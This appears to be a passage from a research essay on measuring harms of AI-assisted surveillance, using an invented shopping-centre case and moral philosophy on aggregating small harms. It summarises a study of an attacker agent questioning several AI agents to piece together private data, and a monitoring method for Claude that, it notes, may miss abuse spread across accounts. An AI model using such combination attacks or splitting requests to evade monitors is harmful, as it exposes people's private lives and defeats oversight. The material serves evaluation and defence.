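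A developer can still measure how much its model adds to a watcher's abilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for testing *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a user's capacity to cause harm with a model's help. It criticises tests that check only whether a model ever produces dangerous content. Applying uplift testing to tracking is this report's own suggestion. An evaluator could film actors who had agreed to take part, then ask sixty recruits to reconstruct one actor's day, half using the model and half an ordinary video player. Comparing the time each group took per correct path would show, before release, how much effort the model saves a watcher.

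The uplift figure would not show how many visitors guards stopped. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites the view that judging social impact requires an explicit account of how AI, people and social structures together produce harm. In the shopping centre, the software flags someone, and a guard reads the flag and either stops the person or doesn't. The supplier can measure the wrong flags, but only the centre can count the stops, so a contract or a regulator would have to require both to publish these numbers.

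### Harm that no single request contains

Suppose a guard asks an AI assistant where the visitor in the red hat was at ten o'clock on Monday, then repeats the question for every hour of the month. A test that scores each reply separately would count a few hundred harmless answers and miss that together they trace the visitor's movements.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call this mistake "trajectory neglect". They argue that an acceptable-looking sample of outputs doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. Accumulated harm is hard to see because it has no dramatic moment, and hard to attribute because people's lives change for many reasons at once. It is also hard to measure, since the evaluator has to choose an outcome, a period and a comparison. They argue by analogy with social media and don't show how often such harm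 occurs. They also caution that a changed user isn't necessarily a harmed one, so an evaluator has to name the bad outcome in advance. For the guard's requests, that outcome could be a path that covers more than one day.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether an attacking agent could question several AI agents in turn and work out something that none of them held. They divided invented records among the agents. One might know which customer number belongs to which name, another what each customer bought, and a third which products suggest which illnesses. The 119 scenarios also included harmless combinations that the agents were supposed to allow, such as spotting a duplicate insurance claim.

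| How the agents decided whether to answer | Sensitive combinations blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | as low as 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Guessing what the questioner was trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing the history of questions and voting | 86–90% | 66–70% |

An evaluator who scored only how well agents blocked attacks would choose the agents that guess at motives, even though those agents spoiled many legitimate tasks. Patil and colleagues preferred the voting method, in which one vote against a request was enough to refuse it. They gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so the test measures roughly the worst case, not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The voting method also requires the agents to pool a record of who asked what, which is itself a small surveillance file on the questioners.

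Companies can look for the same patterns in real use. A request to click a button on a website might come from a software tester or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a way to tell them apart, in which a model summarises each interaction with Anthropic's Claude and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. Company staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. The method flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. It would probably work less well against a group that spread its requests over many accounts, because each account's summary would look innocent.

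People affected by a system can also report what happened to them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) compares two American databases. The consumer finance regulator uses its complaints database mainly to resolve individual complaints, while health officials monitor the vaccine side-effect database for patterns. Analysis of pooled vaccine reports helped show that a rare heart inflammation seemed to be limited to younger men.

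A complaints desk at the shopping centre could likewise review complaints one at a time or together. One innocent teenager's complaint looks like an ordinary mistake, but a month of complaints might show that teenagers make up 40% of the innocent people stopped and only 20% of visitors. Complaints would still miss the 12,870 people a day whom the software flags but nobody stops. These people don't know they were flagged, so they can be found only in the centre's own logs.

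### Adding up small harms

One more camera does a passer-by almost no harm, and the same is true of one more wrong flag that nobody acts on. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a puzzle about such tiny effects, which McMahan (2021) retells in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. A thousand torturers each press a button at the same time, and each button sends the same thousand victims an electric shock too weak to feel. Together, the shocks leave every victim in agony for eight hours. Each "harmless torturer" can say that his own button made no noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit thought that each acts just as wrongly as someone who tortures a single victim alone.

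Parfit was less sure why the torturers act wrongly. One explanation is that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer does a great deal of harm in total. The other appeals to what the torturers do as a group. Parfit first recommended the group explanation as less controversial, then leaned towards the one based on the effects of each act. He withdrew the appeal to groups altogether in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers but found Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable".

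McMahan's answer is the most useful for counting. He changes the case so that each shock is barely perceptible and each torturer has a different thousand victims. A million people now feel a mild annoyance for eight hours. Each button causes the same total pain as before, yet these torturers seem to do something much less serious. McMahan concludes that the wrongness of adding to people's suffering depends partly on how badly off those particular people are.

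If a thousand shops each record the same thousand people once, anyone who combines the records gets a thousand detailed paths. If each shop records a different thousand people, combining the records gives a million isolated sightings that reveal very little. An evaluator who counts only sightings would score the two cases equally.

Wrong flags can pile up in the same way. Suppose 10,000 innocent people visit the centre every week for a year. If the software's errors fall at random, each person gets about five wrong flags. If it always misreads the same people, perhaps because of how they walk, 1,000 of them get 52 each and the other 9,000 get none. The total is 52,000 either way, but in the second case the same 1,000 people are flagged on every visit. A daily error rate of 10% doesn't distinguish the two cases. The centre would have to report how flags are distributed across people, which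 it can do from the paths it already links.

Parfit's cases also apply to the excuse that other companies are already watching. He imagined a single torturer who adds an imperceptible shock to pain that his victims already have from natural causes. Parfit believed that this torturer also acts wrongly, and McMahan sees no moral difference between him and the torturers who act together. By that reasoning, a broker who adds a month of phone locations to someone's detailed file can't defend this by pointing out how much the file already contained. The analogy isn't exact, because records, unlike pain, add up only if someone joins them, so whoever joins them carries more of the responsibility. A fifth copy of the same journey also adds nothing to the file, whereas a fifth shock would still add to the pain.

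Privacy nicks also differ from shocks because each one can make the next feel smaller. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan suggest asking how much easier a new use of technology makes it to watch people, how far it breaks with existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects. They call these rules of thumb, not variables to measure. Adding one more camera to the shopping centre's software looks like a nick, but the software as a whole doesn't, since it makes tracking 120 times faster and affects 100,000 people a day. An evaluator who assesses only additions might therefore never assess the whole system.

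Some people will still doubt that small harms should add up at all. They might say that preventing one stalker from finding one victim matters more than any number of wrong flags. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's reply to this kind of view. Suppose a million people must repeatedly choose between giving one of them an extra year of life and giving each of them an extra minute. If they choose the year every time, and each person has one turn, everybody gains a year but gives up a million minutes, about 1.9 years, and so ends up worse off.

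The argument is good for a system that makes the same small choice every day, but it depends on everyone gaining at some point. It doesn't justify letting teenagers carry most of the burden, which a rule that simply added everything up might allow.

Putting a price on each harm doesn't settle the matter either. *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2* (Cofone, 2025) reports that the European Court of Human Rights awards an average of €16,000 for non-financial harm from a privacy violation, counting only the roughly two-thirds of successful cases in which it awards anything. At €16,000 per wrong flag, one day of wrong flags would cost the centre €152 million. Nobody would accept that figure, but counting the harm as zero would be no more accurate.

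### What an evaluation could report

The scheme below is an original, untested synthesis of published work, much of it about other risks.

| What to report | Who can measure it | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to reconstruct a stranger's path, with and without the model | Developer | Uplift tests in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* |
| How much of a path someone can build over hundreds of requests | Developer | Combination tests by Patil and colleagues |
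| People tracked, flagged, wrongly flagged and treated worse, as separate counts | Organisation using the system | The line between hazards and harms in Rismani and colleagues |
| Burden on the worst-affected people and groups | Organisation using the system | McMahan's argument, applied to records |
| Change since a fixed date and since the last version | Both | *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* |
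| Useful tasks completed | Both | Harmless scenarios in Patil and colleagues |

The scheme has no overall score, which will frustrate a manager deciding whether to release a system. A regulator could still set limits on individual lines, such as a maximum rate of wrong flags for any age group.

### Objections

This scheme counts an innocent teenager stopped by a guard as tracked, flagged, wrongly flagged and treated worse. Adding the numbers of people tracked, flagged and stopped would give 103,130, which is more than the number of visitors. These counts describe stages and should be reported separately, much as a hospital can report infections, admissions and deaths without adding them. Rismani and colleagues separate a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm that someone experiences. Cofone similarly distinguishes losing privacy, which any surveillance causes, from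 being harmed by exploitative surveillance and from suffering further consequences. On that view, the 90,000 paths are losses of privacy and the 95 stops of innocent people are consequences. Whether the paths are also harms depends on what the centre does with them.

Critics could fairly complain that the scheme is lopsided, since it has five lines for harm and only one for benefit. The invented case supports them. Of the 130 people the guards stop, 35 are shoplifters. Guards who stopped visitors at random would need 700 stops to find as many, and 665 of the people stopped would be innocent. So the software could spare hundreds of innocent people if the centre aimed to catch the same number of shoplifters as before. It could also lead to many more stops, because flagging suspects now takes so little effort. Only a record of stops before and after the software was introduced would show which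 happened.

Benefits belong in the report for that reason, but subtracting them from the harms would hide that the shops gain from fewer thefts while the 95 innocent people lose time and dignity. Given the same two figures, a shopkeeper and a wrongly accused teenager can reasonably disagree about whether the exchange is fair.

Publishing any score also gives people a reason to improve the score instead of the system. The shopping centre could give each visitor a new number every ten minutes to make the recorded paths shorter, while keeping a separate table that links the numbers. It could also send flags to an outside security firm and report that its own staff stopped nobody. Reuel and colleagues worry that publicising gaps will encourage superficial compliance. One developer told them that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sales, affect business results or are required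 by regulation.

Counting harm in several units makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one number often worsens another or leaves it unchanged. A company that controls all the data can still game the results. Independent testers help. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluations averaged 2.64 out of 3 for detail, against 0.77 for developers' own reports. But outsiders can test a model far more easily than they can inspect a shopping centre's logs. Outsiders also need limits to check against, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

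The most awkward objection is that counting these harms requires information that privacy advocates want nobody to hold. An evaluator has to know who is a shoplifter to find the wrong flags, and someone has to record people's ages or races to compare groups. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since having staff read conversations that no classifier has flagged also raises privacy concerns.

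A sample removes most of the difficulty. The evaluator could ask 1,000 visitors to volunteer, including 200 teenagers, and delete everyone else's data. If the true rates of wrong flags were 20% for teenagers and 7.5% for others, the sample would usually give estimates of about 14% to 26% for teenagers and about 5% to 10% for others, which is precise enough to reveal the gap. Volunteers wouldn't have to admit to theft, because the coin-flip method that Dwork and Roth describe can estimate the share of shoplifters in a group without revealing any one person's answer. That method adds randomness, so the evaluator would need several thousand volunteers instead of 1,000.

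People who volunteer for an evaluation may differ from people who refuse, and shoplifters seem especially likely to refuse. Using actors or invented records avoids that problem, but the evaluator learns less about real crowds. To learn how a system treats the people who most dislike being watched, an evaluator will probably have to accept a less precise answer or study them without their consent.
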